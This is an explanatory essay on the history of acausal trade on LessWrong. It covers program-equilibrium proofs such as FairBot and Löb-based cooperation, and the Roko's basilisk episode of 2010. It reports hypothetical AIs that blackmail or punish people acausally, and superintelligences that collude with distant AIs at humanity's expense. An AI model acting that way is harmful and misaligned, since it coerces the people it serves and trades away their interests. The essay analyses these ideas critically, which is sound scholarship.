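Nesov came to think from the discussion that an unfriendly AI would be significantly better than a catastrophe that ends civilization and leaves no superintelligence in charge, because the unfriendly AI could trade with the friendly AIs that people might have built. Those friendly AIs would play the part of Omega in the counterfactual mugging, and the unfriendly AI would give them a little of its world. He also thought an AI with values remotely like ours might give us a share out of sympathy. He still considered a friendly AI by far the best outcome.

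With the terms from the example, human value is 0 after a catastrophe, 0.1 under a paperclip AI and 0.71 under a friendly AI that keeps its side of the trade. Moving one percentage point of probability from catastrophe to a paperclip AI would therefore add 0.001 to expected human value. Moving one from a friendly AI to catastrophe would subtract 0.0071, about seven times as much. This fits Nesov's warning that it is never good to make an unfriendly AI more likely at the expense of a friendly one. His further reason was that unfriendly AIs have nobody to trade with if no friendly AI was ever likely. Reducing the chance of a friendly AI therefore also reduces what people can expect from unfriendly ones.

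Shulman thought the practical importance of this depended on how much better a small share of the future is than nothing, compared with how much better a large share is than a small one. If the first difference is much greater, people should worry less about their individual or national shares and cooperate more. PhilGoetz, another participant, questioned a different part of the ranking. He saw no reason to assume that a future without a single AI in charge would be a disaster, and compared that assumption to an eighteenth-century belief that only a monarchy could be stable.

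A longer LessWrong comment presented the same ranking, and a reader later asked its author whether it still seemed right. The author called it a best guess, but was significantly less certain than before and didn't see how anyone could use it. The reader suggested building an unfriendly AI in advance and keeping it in "an encrypted glass case", to be switched on only if extinction was otherwise imminent. The reader admitted that this could easily go wrong. More than a decade later, people were still arguing about whether an unfriendly AI would spare anyone for such reasons.

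### How the partners would find each other

Dai had a more basic worry about the "combinatorial explosion" of potential trading partners, and asked how they would find each other.

Nesov compared this to ordinary planning. An action might lead to far too many futures for anyone to pick out each one, but people can still judge whether it improves things "in bulk". He thought an agent could trade in the same way, usually without knowing exactly who its partners were, by estimating whether its actions were on balance what they would want.

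JoshuaZ asked whether the number of future worlds with any significant probability wasn't much smaller. This is the weak point of the comparison. Someone planning a journey knows a lot about the world in which it will take place, which rules out nearly all imaginable outcomes. An agent considering every possible world starts without such knowledge, so its partners' wishes might largely cancel out.

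In an undated reply, Nesov agreed that it was a bad analogy. He no longer endorsed the claim that "global acausal trade is probably feasible", though he still thought it was possible in theory. This was an important change of mind, because he had been the main advocate of the idea in both threads. His earlier comments show that he had worked out a version of acausal trade by the middle of 2009, but not that he continued to believe it would happen.

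### Would trading AIs all want the same thing?

In June 2012, a reader called jsalvatier posted *A question about acausal trade* after a discussion at a LessWrong meetup in Seattle. In it, jsalvatier reported being unable to find a good introduction to the subject, although Fox's entry had been on the LessWrong wiki since 12 March. The post's argument resembled the one Dai had put to Nesov three years earlier, but jsalvatier hadn't seen it before and suspected a mistake.

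The argument had two premises. The first was that the universe is large and contains many civilizations that build AIs, most of them too far apart ever to meet. The second was that something like timeless or updateless decision theory is correct, so many of the AIs use it. At first their goals differ widely, because their makers evolved differently. Each AI studies the universe, estimates the others' likely goals, and trades with them. Since there are so many others, it bargains away most of its influence over its own region. Its original goals then have little effect on what it does, and every AI acts as if it had the same combined utility function (a numerical measure of how good each outcome is).

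In one reply, a commenter asked what happens if you replace "acausal" with "causal", and whether ordinary trade leaves everyone with the same utility function. Another reply cited the Coase theorem, according to which people who can bargain freely and without cost will reach an efficient outcome, whoever owns what at the start. Agents who bargain perfectly do maximize a single measure of welfare together, and how much each agent's wishes count in it depends on what that agent had to offer. But a baker who sells bread to a brewer doesn't take on the brewer's goals. This matches Nesov's earlier point about merging, that the single utility function describes what the traders do together and needn't replace their own goals.

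That answers the puzzle about identical goals, but it doesn't settle how much of any one region its people would keep. Another commenter thought an AI would be making a poor trade if it gave up influence nearby for slightly more influence everywhere else. A more reasonable AI, in this commenter's view, would trade away influence over distant places, because the AIs there presumably care about them more. The commenter's example used two alien species from a story by Yudkowsky, the Babyeaters, who eat their own children, and the Superhappies, who want to rid everyone of pain. Our AI would have to let the Babyeaters go on eating their babies, and in return the Superhappies' AI would let us keep our pain. Ideally, the agreement would protect a species even before it had built an AI.

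Such a pact is useful only when one AI could reach another's territory. In jsalvatier's universe, most civilizations will never meet, so they have no distant influence to give up and can trade only by changing what they do at home. How much they should change depends on how much they care about distant places and on how many partners they have. Suppose each of several civilizations controls one region. Each values the square root of its share of its own region, plus *d* times the square root of its share of every other region. If each has *n* partners, the best symmetrical trade leaves it with 1/(1 + *nd*²) of its own region:

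| How much a distant region matters (*d*) | Kept at home with one partner | Kept at home with 1,000 partners |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.1% |
| 0.5 | 80% | 0.4% |
| 0.1 | 99% | 9% |

A civilization that cares mostly about its own region keeps nearly all of that region for itself if it has one trading partner. With a thousand partners, it gives most of the region away, even if it cares only a tenth as much about each distant region, because small gains in a thousand places add up to a lot. So jsalvatier's argument holds if concern for distant places adds up in this way. If people's total concern for everything beyond their own region has a fixed limit, however many regions there are, they will keep nearly everything at home.

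Readers also disagreed about whether the outcome would be bad. After thinking about it, one felt it might be the best possible result. Another feared that an AI would shape our civilization into a twisted version of what aliens might like. It might even wipe us out to please "Evil Abhorrent Alien Race #176", so that any AI that race built would wipe out its makers to please us.

All this assumes that an AI could work out what distant aliens want. Someone in the thread proposed that it might do so by predicting what kinds of planets exist, how life would evolve on them, and what goals the resulting civilizations would have. A sceptic replied that evolution could produce almost any goal. Sexual selection, for example, can exaggerate a trait far beyond any practical use because mates come to prefer it.

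The reply was that an AI should consider the expected number of partners with a particular goal, not just the probability that any exist. If a goal has a one in a thousand chance of occurring at all, but a million civilizations would share it if it did, the expected number is 1,000. The sceptic agreed that numbers mattered but objected that these had no basis. The sceptic was unsure whether a superintelligence in an empty room could work out facts about minds it had never encountered, but leaned towards thinking it couldn't.

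Another commenter doubted that an AI could use this method to work out anybody's specific goals. To predict what a partner will do, the AI would have to simulate another AI that is simulating it. The commenter compared this to getting "a manhole cover through its own manhole" by first putting the cover in a box, and suggested setting the problem aside and trying a simple model with robots that lay tiles of different colours.

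## Proofs about programs that read each other's source code

If A's choice depends on a prediction of B, and B's choice depends on a prediction of A, it is hard to see how either could finish deciding. Yudkowsky had no general answer to this in 2009, and a LessWrong commenter in 2012 suggested setting the problem aside. By then, a partial answer had come from a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which the players are computer programs that read each other's source code before they move.

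### A program that cooperates with its own copy

Economists began to study this game in the 1980s, as Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) recount in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*. Ken Binmore imagined players who exchange complete descriptions of themselves before a game, though he still thought it irrational to cooperate. R. Preston McAfee in 1984 and J. V. Howard in 1988 each described a program that cooperates if its opponent's source code is identical to its own and otherwise defects. Later writers named this program CliqueBot. A program can contain a description of its own code through a technique called quining.

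In 2004, the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz treated the choice of a program as a move in a larger game. A pair of programs is a program equilibrium if neither player could do better by submitting a different program. With the payoffs of the two civilizations, two CliqueBots get 2 each. A CliqueBot defects against any other program, which then gets at most 1, so neither player has a reason to switch. Even a causal decision theorist could submit CliqueBot, because the opponent's program reads the submitted program and reacts to it.

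CliqueBot's weakness is that it defects against another CliqueBot if their code differs by even one space. Barasz and colleagues compare a population of CliqueBots to "an all-out war between incompatible cliques". You could give the program a list of other acceptable programs, but the list would include only those somebody had thought of in advance. Two civilizations that have never met are very unlikely to write the same program character for character.

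LessWrong readers had worked out the same trick independently. Vladimir Slepnev, who wrote on the site as cousin_it, came across Tennenholtz's paper by accident. In *AI cooperation is already studied in academia as "program equilibrium"* (2012), he wrote that the discovery had given him "a mini-crisis of faith". He had searched for earlier work and had asked the mathematician Patrick LaVictoire to search too, but neither had found any. As far as Slepnev knew, though, academics had not yet taken the next step, which he had taken two years earlier.

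### Replacing the comparison with a proof

In *AI cooperation in practice*, Slepnev (2010) posed a puzzle about two programs. Each one checks every possible proof up to some enormous length for one showing that it and its opponent return the same answer. If it finds one, it cooperates, and otherwise it defects. The programs can be very different in other respects, and Slepnev imagined an AI built by humans facing "an extraterrestrial crystalloid AI". He thought they would cooperate, but he had been studying the logic for only four days and warned that his proof was probably wrong or incomplete. The idea held up, and Barasz and colleagues later credited him with the theorem at the centre of their paper.

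One reader objected that the program would contradict itself when it played a rock, which always defects. We can prove that the program will defect against the rock, the reader argued, so the program should find a proof that both return the same answer, and therefore cooperate. Slepnev replied that our proof assumes that the program's proof checker never accepts a falsehood. The program's own proofs can't rely on this assumption, because Gödel's second incompleteness theorem shows that no consistent formal system of the relevant kind can prove its own consistency. We can therefore know that the program will defect, although it will never find a proof of this itself.

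Two programs that ran each other would never stop. Proof search avoids this because a proof can show what a program does without running it, just as you can prove that the sum of two odd numbers is even without adding any particular pair.

### Löb's theorem and FairBot

Barasz and colleagues developed the general theory at a MIRI workshop in April 2013. Their basic program, FairBot, cooperates if and only if its opponent's cooperation with it can be proved in Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers. If those axioms prove only truths, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it. They call a program with this property unexploitable.

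It isn't obvious what FairBot does against another FairBot, since mutual cooperation and mutual defection both look consistent. A theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 settles the question. Write ⊢ φ for "Peano arithmetic proves φ", and □φ for the sentence of arithmetic that states that φ has a proof. (Arithmetic can express this because every proof can be coded as a number.) Löb's theorem is:

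If ⊢ □φ → φ, then ⊢ φ.

By Löb's theorem, if the axioms prove "if φ is provable, then φ is true", they also prove φ. So they can prove that conditional only for sentences that they prove anyway, even though we believe that whatever they prove is true. If they proved the conditional for every φ, they would prove everything, including 0 = 1.

The usual proof uses an extra sentence ψ that is equivalent to "if ψ is provable, then φ". Suppose ψ is provable. Then the axioms prove "if ψ is provable, then φ", and they also prove that ψ is provable, so they prove φ. By the premise of the theorem, φ is therefore true. This argument proves that if ψ is provable, then φ, which is equivalent to ψ. So ψ is provable, and φ follows.

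To apply this to two FairBots, let A be the sentence "the first cooperates with the second" and B the sentence "the second cooperates with the first":

1. ⊢ □A → B and ⊢ □B → A, because each FairBot cooperates if there is a proof that the other does.
2. ⊢ □(A and B) → (□A and □B), because a proof that both cooperate is also a proof that each does.
3. ⊢ □(A and B) → (A and B), from steps 1 and 2.
4. ⊢ A and B, by Löb's theorem.

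So both FairBots cooperate. Neither has to finish modelling the other first, because a proof about the pair covers both at once. The two programs can be written in different programming languages and can even use different axioms, provided their systems share enough logic to carry out this argument. In a workshop version of the paper, LaVictoire and colleagues (2014) stress that such programs can cooperate without any prior coordination, as strangers would have to.

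Whether programs that read each other's source code cooperate depends on which action requires a proof, so the theorem does not show that minds that study each other will tend to cooperate. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) compares DupocBot, a FairBot that searches proofs only up to a fixed length, with CupodBot, which cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent defects. The paper proves that if you exchange "cooperate" and "defect" throughout two programs, you also exchange them in the outcome. Two DupocBots cooperate when the limit is large enough, so two CupodBots with the same limit defect, even though CupodBot sounds more generous. When a DupocBot meets a CupodBot, the first defects and the second cooperates, which answers a question open since 2022.

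### Why PrudentBot was added

FairBot cooperates even with CooperateBot, a program that always cooperates. It would score 1 more by defecting, since CooperateBot would cooperate anyway. Barasz and colleagues thought this was a mistake, though it seemed like decency to some readers. They compared FairBot to a person with a cold who infects friends to repay the virus for not mutating into something worse. The virus didn't "defect" by mutating, but that didn't depend on anything its host would do.

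PrudentBot therefore cooperates if Peano arithmetic proves that the opponent cooperates with it, and if a slightly stronger system, PA+1, proves that the opponent defects against DefectBot, which always defects. PA+1 adds the axiom that Peano arithmetic is consistent. PrudentBot needs this axiom to prove that FairBot defects against DefectBot. FairBot defects because Peano arithmetic cannot prove that DefectBot cooperates, but if Peano arithmetic were inconsistent, it would prove every statement, including that one.

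PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot, defects against CooperateBot and can't be exploited. It meets a commenter's condition for acausal trade on the apple post, that you should cooperate only with a partner whose behaviour depends on yours. Barasz and colleagues prove that a program of this general kind needs to refer to a third program. If it considers only how its opponent treats it, and it provably cooperates with FairBot, then it also cooperates with CooperateBot.

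No program, including PrudentBot, is the best possible, because for any program you submit, somebody could write an opponent that defects against it and cooperates with everything else. Barasz and colleagues looked for a weaker standard of optimality that would avoid this problem, but left the question open.

### Provers with limited time and memory

FairBot as defined may search forever for a proof. Slepnev had limited the length of the proofs his programs searched, and in *Loebian cooperation version 2* (2012) he explained why the required proof might fit within that limit. The proof has to mention the limit, but only by writing the number down. A limit of a trillion symbols takes 13 digits to write, so the limit can grow far faster than the proof. The draft stated a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length, but left the space for the theorem's proof blank.

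Critch (2016) proved such a theorem in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, and the *Journal of Symbolic Logic* published a later version in 2019. Critch's FairBot<sub>k</sub> searches only proofs of up to *k* symbols, so it always stops. Two copies cooperate once *k* is large enough. The theorem therefore does not assume that the players have unlimited resources. It also shows that cooperation does not need an endless chain of proofs about proofs, which no limited search could contain.

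*Math for AI safety* (Levine 2026) lists how large *k* has to be as an open problem, and notes that someone must first establish a technical condition of Critch's theorem for a specific proof system. The answer matters in practice because blind search can find only short proofs. Slepnev guessed that his programs would need a proof of about 10,000 symbols, and one reader estimated that blind search could reach lengths of about 50 on a home computer and 500 on a computer the size of the universe. Finding proofs intelligently is much more promising. Duclaux and colleagues have put the theory into Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and Levine reports that they have an automated system that writes the cooperation proofs for pairs of programs.

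### Payor's lemma

Critch (2023), in *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem*, gave a shorter argument based on a lemma by James Payor. Let *x* be the statement that everyone in a group cooperates. The lemma is:

If ⊢ □(□*x* → *x*) → *x*, then ⊢ *x*.

A follow-up post, *Payor's Lemma in Natural Language*, reads □*x* → *x* as a statement of trustworthiness: if the group verifies that it will cooperate, it will. The lemma then assumes that the group cooperates whenever it can verify that it is trustworthy in this sense. If each member adopts that policy, the group satisfies the assumption, and its cooperation follows in six steps:

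1. ⊢ *x* → (□*x* → *x*). If the group cooperates, it is trustworthy.
2. ⊢ □*x* → □(□*x* → *x*). If it verifiably cooperates, it is verifiably trustworthy.
3. ⊢ □(□*x* → *x*) → *x*. This is the assumption.
4. ⊢ □*x* → *x*, from steps 2 and 3. The group is trustworthy.
5. ⊢ □(□*x* → *x*), from step 4. It is verifiably trustworthy.
6. ⊢ *x*, from steps 3 and 5. The group cooperates.

This argument doesn't need Löb's theorem or the extra sentence ψ, and Critch counted about 6 lines of logic instead of 18. But it doesn't assume any less about what the players know. *Is there only one FairBot?* (2026) points out that, for two players, Payor's condition and the one in Slepnev's puzzle are both logically equivalent to the original FairBot's. The lemma therefore gives a simpler proof about the same program.

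Payor's lemma may be more useful when players are uncertain. *Comparing Payor & Löb* (2025) argues that cooperation based on Löb's theorem is fragile, because a small difference in the strength of two players' proof systems can prevent it even if both players are almost sure that both systems are sound. The post suggests that Payor's lemma could extend to probabilities more easily, but doesn't give a decision procedure that uses it.

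### Ending the regress by chance

Proof is a poor tool if the opponent is a large neural network, because it may be impossible to prove anything useful about its output. Caspar Oesterheld had proposed a program in 2019 that runs its opponent instead. With a small probability ε, it cooperates without running the opponent. Otherwise it simulates the opponent and copies its move. Two such programs simulate each other in a chain, which ends when one of them eventually cooperates by chance. If ε is 5%, this takes 19 simulations on average. With the payoffs of the two civilizations, a program that always defects against this one gets 0.05 × 3 + 0.95 × 1 = 1.10 on average, so it would do better to cooperate and get 2.

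The method fails with three players. Each program has to simulate two others, so at the same ε each simulation leads to 1.9 more on average, and the number of simulations grows without limit. In *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) solved this by giving all the programs the same random sequence, which fixes in advance how deep the simulations can go. Their programs can sustain any feasible outcome that is better for each player than the worst the others could force on it. They also proved that without shared randomness, which distant civilizations have no obvious way to obtain, simulation can't achieve everything Tennenholtz's programs can.

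### Players who cannot see each other's code

These results show that mutual prediction doesn't have to lead to an infinite regress. Barasz and colleagues asked whether the results also imply that sufficiently intelligent agents will cooperate in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. They answered, "In a word, no, not yet," mainly because real agents don't have a perfectly reliable way to exchange source code. The same objection applies to acausal trade between civilizations in separate worlds, which can't exchange anything.

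Cooperation is also possible with less information. In *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium*, a 2023 paper by Oesterheld and others, each player chooses a threshold and sees only the difference between the two thresholds plus a random number between 0 and 1. A player cooperates if this total is at or below its own threshold, so two players with a threshold of 1 always cooperate. If one of them lowers its threshold by 0.1, it cooperates 20 percentage points less often, and the other cooperates 10 points less often because the thresholds now differ. With the two civilizations' payoffs, the player that lowered its threshold saves 0.2 by cooperating less and loses 0.2 from the other's reduced cooperation, so it has no reason to deviate.

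Duclaux and colleagues consider programs that receive only a probability distribution over possible opponents. They prove that if each player can change what its program does without changing what the other receives, the only stable outcomes in which neither player randomizes are those of the original game. In a prisoner's dilemma, that means mutual defection. Two civilizations with no contact are in this position, because if one decided to keep its resources, nothing the other can observe would change.

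An evidential reasoner can reject that conclusion, because Duclaux and colleagues test whether an outcome is stable by changing one player's program while keeping the other's the same. Lewis likewise assumed that one prisoner's choice could change while the other's stayed the same, which Hofstadter and Drescher denied. So the theorem doesn't refute the case for cooperating with a distant agent who reasons as you do. But the proofs about FairBot don't support that case either, because they involve programs that respond to the code they read, whereas in acausal trade A would have to deduce B's reasoning without any code to read.

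The proofs also don't determine which deal the programs reach. Suppose A always gives and B gives three quarters of the time. A then gets 1.5 and B gets 2.25, both more than the 1 each would get if both kept their resources. By Tennenholtz's results, suitable programs can sustain this deal, its mirror image or the equal one. But if A's program looks for a proof that B will accept the equal deal, while B's looks for a proof that A will accept the lopsided one, both searches may fail, and both agents then keep their resources. Barasz and colleagues acknowledged that programs like theirs turn other games into bargaining problems without solving them, a difficulty that Critch's 2023 essay and later models of acausal bargaining address. Barasz and colleagues expected agreement to be even harder when three agents must divide a prize that they lose unless a majority accepts the same split.

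## The deleted post of July 2010 and its effect on public discussion

If another player can read a program's code, the program can make threats as well as promises. On 23 July 2010, about a month after Shulman's comments on acausal trade, a LessWrong contributor called Roko argued that a future AI might make such threats against people alive today. Yudkowsky deleted the post within hours and banned the topic. People came to call the argument "Roko's basilisk", after the legendary reptile that kills with a glance, and it is now probably better known than acausal trade.

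### A friendly AI that punishes its supporters

Roko wrote for people who donated to the Singularity Institute (now MIRI) or to other efforts against existential risks (threats to humanity's survival). He assumed that the Institute would build a friendly AI that followed humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition", Yudkowsky's term for what people would want if they knew more and had thought more carefully. Such an AI would prefer to have existed sooner, because it could have saved the roughly 150,000 people who die every day.

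Roko suggested that the AI might therefore have a policy of punishing anyone who knew about existential risks but did not give all their disposable income to reducing them. People who foresaw the punishment would give more, so the AI would arrive earlier. Those who had never heard of the problem would be safe, while the less generous donors might live in hell. Thinking about the threat would increase the danger, because a threat can influence only people who have thought of it.

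LessWrong's wiki entry, *Roko's basilisk*, reconstructs the reasoning with two agents. Alice lives first and knows Bob's source code. Bob will do things she likes if she leaves him a large sum of money, and things she dislikes if she doesn't. If Bob follows causal decision theory, Alice can ignore him, because she can see that he won't waste resources responding to a choice she has already made. But if he follows timeless or updateless decision theory, he may regard her model of him as another run of his own computation. His decision to punish nonpayment would then be part of what makes her pay, just as cooperating is part of what makes a twin cooperate.

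Roko also offered donors a way out that relied on Everett branches. He argued that if you buy a lottery ticket and firmly resolve to donate all the winnings, a version of you in some branch will win and pay what the AI wants. A commenter asked whether he was really doing this, and he answered "sure".

Roko wasn't the first to worry about such threats. According to the entry *Roko's basilisk* on RationalWiki, a site critical of LessWrong, Armstrong had written about "acausal blackmail" in March 2010. Roko mentioned that somebody at the Institute was already having nightmares about being punished.

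Unlike an acausal trade, which leaves both parties better off than if neither had considered the other, the threat would leave Roko's donors worse off than if the AI had never considered them. Nelson's deterrence proposal had started as a threat by people against an AI, and others had turned it into an exchange. Roko made it a threat again, this time by an AI against people.

Roko meant this as an objection to the Institute's plans. When a commenter said that such threats would bring a mob with pitchforks to the Institute's gates, he replied that he was on the mob's side. He wanted the designers to replace extrapolated volition with something that couldn't punish people who were trying to help.

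### The deletion and the ban

Many commenters rejected the argument, mainly because an AI that already existed would have no reason to punish anyone. RationalWiki also mentions some who complained that Roko had put them in danger by making them read it.

Yudkowsky called Roko an idiot. He wrote that blackmailers have a motive to carry out their threats only if someone thinks about them in enough detail. He thought the right policy was obviously to accept beneficial acausal trades and ignore acausal blackmail, although nobody had yet proved this formally. He also doubted that anyone foolish enough to think about blackmailers in such detail knew enough to put themselves at risk. In his deletion notice, he wrote that he removed the post because it had "caused actual psychological damage to at least some readers".

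Roko deleted his other posts and left the site. He came back briefly a few months later to write that he wished he had never learned about these ideas. Moderators kept removing discussions of the basilisk, most of which argued against it, so anxious readers had trouble finding reassurance. Yudkowsky opened an uncensored thread on Reddit about two and a half years after the post, and LessWrong lifted its ban in October 2015.

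In 2014, Yudkowsky said that he had never believed Roko's scenario, but had feared that some unknown variant might work and saw no benefit to anyone in reading about it. Some LessWrong readers didn't accept this, because he had written in his original comment that Roko potentially gave superintelligences more reason to do terrible things. But he also doubted in that comment that anybody knew enough to be blackmailed, which fits his later account reasonably well. He admitted that shouting at Roko had been foolish and that deleting the post had been a huge mistake.

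### Whether the threat could work

The commenters mainly objected that punishment can't change the past. By the time the AI exists, people have already given or not given, so torturing them only uses up resources.

Yudkowsky acknowledged that anyone who favours cooperating in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma also has to consider what else that reasoning implies. An updateless agent pays Omega after losing the coin toss, when paying can no longer help. It might likewise carry out a threat when doing so can no longer help, if a policy of carrying out threats had made people more generous.

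Suppose the AI gains *G* from a gift and loses *C* by punishing someone. Let *a* be the probability that a person gives if the AI really would punish, and *b* the probability if it would not. If the AI punishes everyone who doesn't give, its average net gain per person is (*a* − *b*) × *G* − (1 − *a*) × *C*. If *G* is 100 times *C* and *a* is 5%, the AI benefits from this policy when *a* exceeds *b* by more than 0.95 percentage points. So the threat wouldn't have to influence many people if *C* were small compared with *G*.

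But *a* exceeds *b* only if people can distinguish an AI that would punish from one that merely benefits from their fear. If they can't, *a* equals *b* and punishing is a waste. The AI would rather have people believe the threat and then not carry it out, so they would need detailed knowledge of its code to tell whether it was bluffing. Yudkowsky thought nobody on Earth knew enough to be blackmailed this way, even if they tried. If the threat leads people to fight the AI instead of funding it, *a* is lower than *b*.

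This is the best answer to Roko, but it also counts against some acausal trades. If people can't predict a superintelligence well enough to be threatened by it, they probably can't predict one well enough to trade with it either. Yudkowsky was consistent on this point in his 2010 comment, where he advised leaving any worthwhile trades to a friendly AI.

Another defence is a policy of ignoring blackmail. If the AI knows that you won't give in, it gains nothing by threatening you. In *Todays xkcd*, a LessWrong discussion from November 2014, a commenter, Jiro, replied that the AI could commit itself to punishing even people who refuse. It would lose a little each time somebody refused, but it might gain on average because others would give in. Jiro also doubted that people could bind themselves to refuse. Another commenter pointed out that your own refusal doesn't fully protect you, because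 other people may still make the threat worthwhile.

Jiro's reply shows that refusing isn't a guarantee, but not that the AI would choose to make the threat. The AI benefits from committing to the threat only if enough people give in, and people can also commit to refusing. A participant called bogus asked why an AI with so much to offer wouldn't simply reward its creators. According to the LessWrong entry, nobody has formally defined an equilibrium free of blackmail, so Yudkowsky's "obvious" policy remains a plausible aim for a decision theory, not a proven result.

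Yudkowsky pointed out in the original discussion that one can also imagine an AI that punishes people for doing what Roko's AI wants. Roko accepted in 2020 that his argument has the same weakness as Pascal's wager, which ignores other possible gods.

A commenter called RowanE answered that the possibilities needn't cancel out. Any future AI will be built by people, so we know something about what it might want, and an AI that wishes it had been built sooner is easier to imagine than one that wishes it hadn't. That is a fair point about AIs in general, but rival projects could produce AIs that each punish the other's supporters. Knowing that both AIs would want to exist doesn't tell you which to support.

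Another reader extended the idea of competing AIs in a comment on *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk*. One AI could promise rewards as well as punishments, the next could ask for $1,000 instead of your whole life's work, and another could ask for one cent. If people dislike living in a world with torture, the most attractive AI would offer only rewards. In this reader's version, competition turns the threat back into a trade, though someone objected that the AIs could all be lying.

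A later LessWrong post, *Roko's basilisk may work on humans*, defends a version that replaces the benevolent AI with one whose goals depend on its own existence. This removes the oddity of a friendly AI that tortures its supporters, but people still have to predict the AI and choose among its rivals.

### How the basilisk became famous

At first people on LessWrong called the deleted post "the Forbidden Post". One commenter had compared it to David Langford's 1988 story *BLIT*, in which an image called a basilisk kills anyone who sees it. Slepnev, who had posed the puzzle about programs that search for proofs, coined the name "Roko's basilisk" in early 2011.

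By then an anonymous editor had added the affair to RationalWiki's article on LessWrong, stating that LessWrong's users really believed the idea. The addition grew into a separate article, which RationalWiki's editors say they created because distressed LessWrong readers were emailing them for help. For several years it was the main public source on the argument, since LessWrong's users couldn't discuss the argument on their own site.

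The story reached a much larger audience in 2014. A MetaFilter thread of 15 June, *posting such things on an Internet forum could cause incalculable harm* (2014), quoted RationalWiki and joked that readers might now be in danger of eternal torture. In July, David Auerbach wrote about it in a Slate article titled "The Most Terrifying Thought Experiment of All Time". The webcomic xkcd mentioned it in November. In 2018, The Conversation's *Elon Musk, Grimes, and the philosophical thought experiment that brought them together* retold it in an account of a celebrity romance.

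Rob Bensinger tried to correct the record in October 2015 with *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk*. He pointed out that Auerbach had described LessWrong's users as frightened without establishing how many believed the argument. He also objected to RationalWiki's suggestion that people used the argument to solicit donations, since Roko had argued that nobody should build such an AI. Bensinger blamed the ban for much of the confusion. One commenter thought he had overcorrected, because many users had rejected Roko's version but still considered something like the basilisk plausible.

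The correction had limited success. According to *Explaining Roko's Basilisk* (2020), the basilisk was by then basically a meme for mocking LessWrong or technology enthusiasts in general. IFLScience's *Roko's Basilisk* presents it as a "banned" thought experiment. A critic of Yudkowsky's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* uses it against him in *I probably should have worked in a Matrix reference*.

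These accounts gave many people their first impression of acausal trade. Auerbach called the threat a "trade", and RationalWiki advises readers to replace "acausal trade" with "prayer". The effect is visible even on LessWrong. *Could Roko's basilisk acausally bargain with a paperclip maximizer?* starts with the basilisk and asks whether it could offer AIs part of the light cone in return for sparing humanity. Nesov had described nearly the same exchange in 2009, but this writer reached it by modifying Roko's threat.

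### Whether people became reluctant to discuss acausal trade

The episode provides some evidence about why people wrote less openly about acausal trade than they might have. It doesn't show whether the idea is sound, since people may be wrong to panic over an argument or to laugh at it.

The clearest evidence comes from Yudkowsky, who wrote in 2014 that he was not discussing other obstacles to the basilisk in case his reasoning had a flaw and somebody found a way around them. That November he still asked people to discuss the basilisk somewhere other than LessWrong, though he allowed the xkcd thread to continue. In that thread, JoshuaFox wanted him to explain why people shouldn't discuss other, very different kinds of acausal negotiation, including any that someone had discovered but kept private. Another participant told Jiro that it wasn't his fault he didn't understand acausal trade, because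 moderators had suppressed the posts he needed.

The ban didn't stop all discussion. People debated acausal trade at length in jsalvatier's thread of June 2012. jsalvatier had noticed that the subject lacked a good introduction. This might be a result of the ban, but it might equally be because few people understood it and Nesov had never written the post he promised. Nobody can know how many posts people decided not to write because of the ban.

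A 2016 survey of current and former LessWrong users provides better evidence that the topic upset some readers. Of the 1,606 people who answered a question about whether they had ever felt anxious about the basilisk, 142 (8.8%) said yes and another 189 (11.8%) said yes, but only because they worried about everything. The respondents chose to take part, so these percentages may not hold for all LessWrong readers. People can also feel anxious about an argument without believing it.

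Critch found in 2023 that acausal trade was still distressing people. In *acausal normalcy*, he wrote that he knew of no powerful information hazard (knowledge that harms people who learn it) in the subject that holds up under clear reasoning, and that he was saying so to comfort readers. *Worrying less about acausal extortion*, a LessWrong post for frightened readers, also offers reassurance, saying that such threats don't work on humans. But it adds that if there were risky exceptions, thinking about them would presumably do more harm than good. Yudkowsky deleted Roko's post for a similar reason.

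## The 2012 wiki entry and the standard examples

Joshua Fox started an entry on acausal trade for LessWrong's wiki in March 2012, while the site still banned discussion of the basilisk. (He is probably the JoshuaFox of the 2014 thread about the xkcd comic.) The entry mentions threats in passing but is otherwise about exchanges that benefit both sides.

The 2012 wiki entry became the page that people linked to when they used the term "acausal trade". The blogger Scott Alexander linked to it when he explained the idea in *The Hour I First Believed* (2018), and the EA Forum's editors cite it. A reference entry can standardize how people use a term, but Alexander's link is evidence of what he meant by "acausal trade" and has no bearing on whether anyone could carry one out.

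In September 2020, LessWrong's staff republished Fox's text in *Gems from the Wiki*, a series of old entries that most of the staff had never read. They credited him with most of the work and listed eight other editors, including Nesov. Some of the text must have been written after 2012, because it refers to functional decision theory, which dates from 2017.

### From copies to strangers

In acausal trade, according to the LessWrong entry, two agents "each benefit by predicting what the other wants and doing it". They may be unable to communicate or affect each other, and may have no direct evidence that the other exists. The entry later explains that an agent benefits from doing what the other wants because each knows that the other can probably predict whether it will cooperate, and will cooperate or defect accordingly.

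Fox traced the idea to Hofstadter's superrationality and then to Drescher. Hofstadter and Drescher both relied on the players reasoning alike. Acausal trade does not require this similarity, so the agents can also have different goals.

Fox's account omits Nelson, Nesov and Shulman, who took the last step toward the idea of acausal trade, even though Nesov helped edit it. Nelson's rogue AI and Nesov's paperclip maximizer both had goals unlike ours, and Shulman was writing about "acausal trade" by 2010. The 2020 version also dates Drescher's book to 1996, ten years too early.

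Dropping the similarity also removes the reason Hofstadter and Drescher gave for expecting the other player to cooperate. Fox and his co-editors suggest that agents might still predict each other by knowing each other's source code, noticing that their minds work alike, or simulating each other. Otherwise, an agent might know only what the other's goals are, that it is very good at pursuing them, and that it has a use for resources.

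Strangers in separate universes would probably have to rely on this last kind of knowledge, and the argument for it is the weakest. The editors reason that if one agent could do best by defecting, so could the other, and both would end up worse off, so cooperating must be optimal. This is Hofstadter's argument again, and it works only if both agents reason in the same way, a requirement the entry had dropped. An agent that reasons differently might defect alone.

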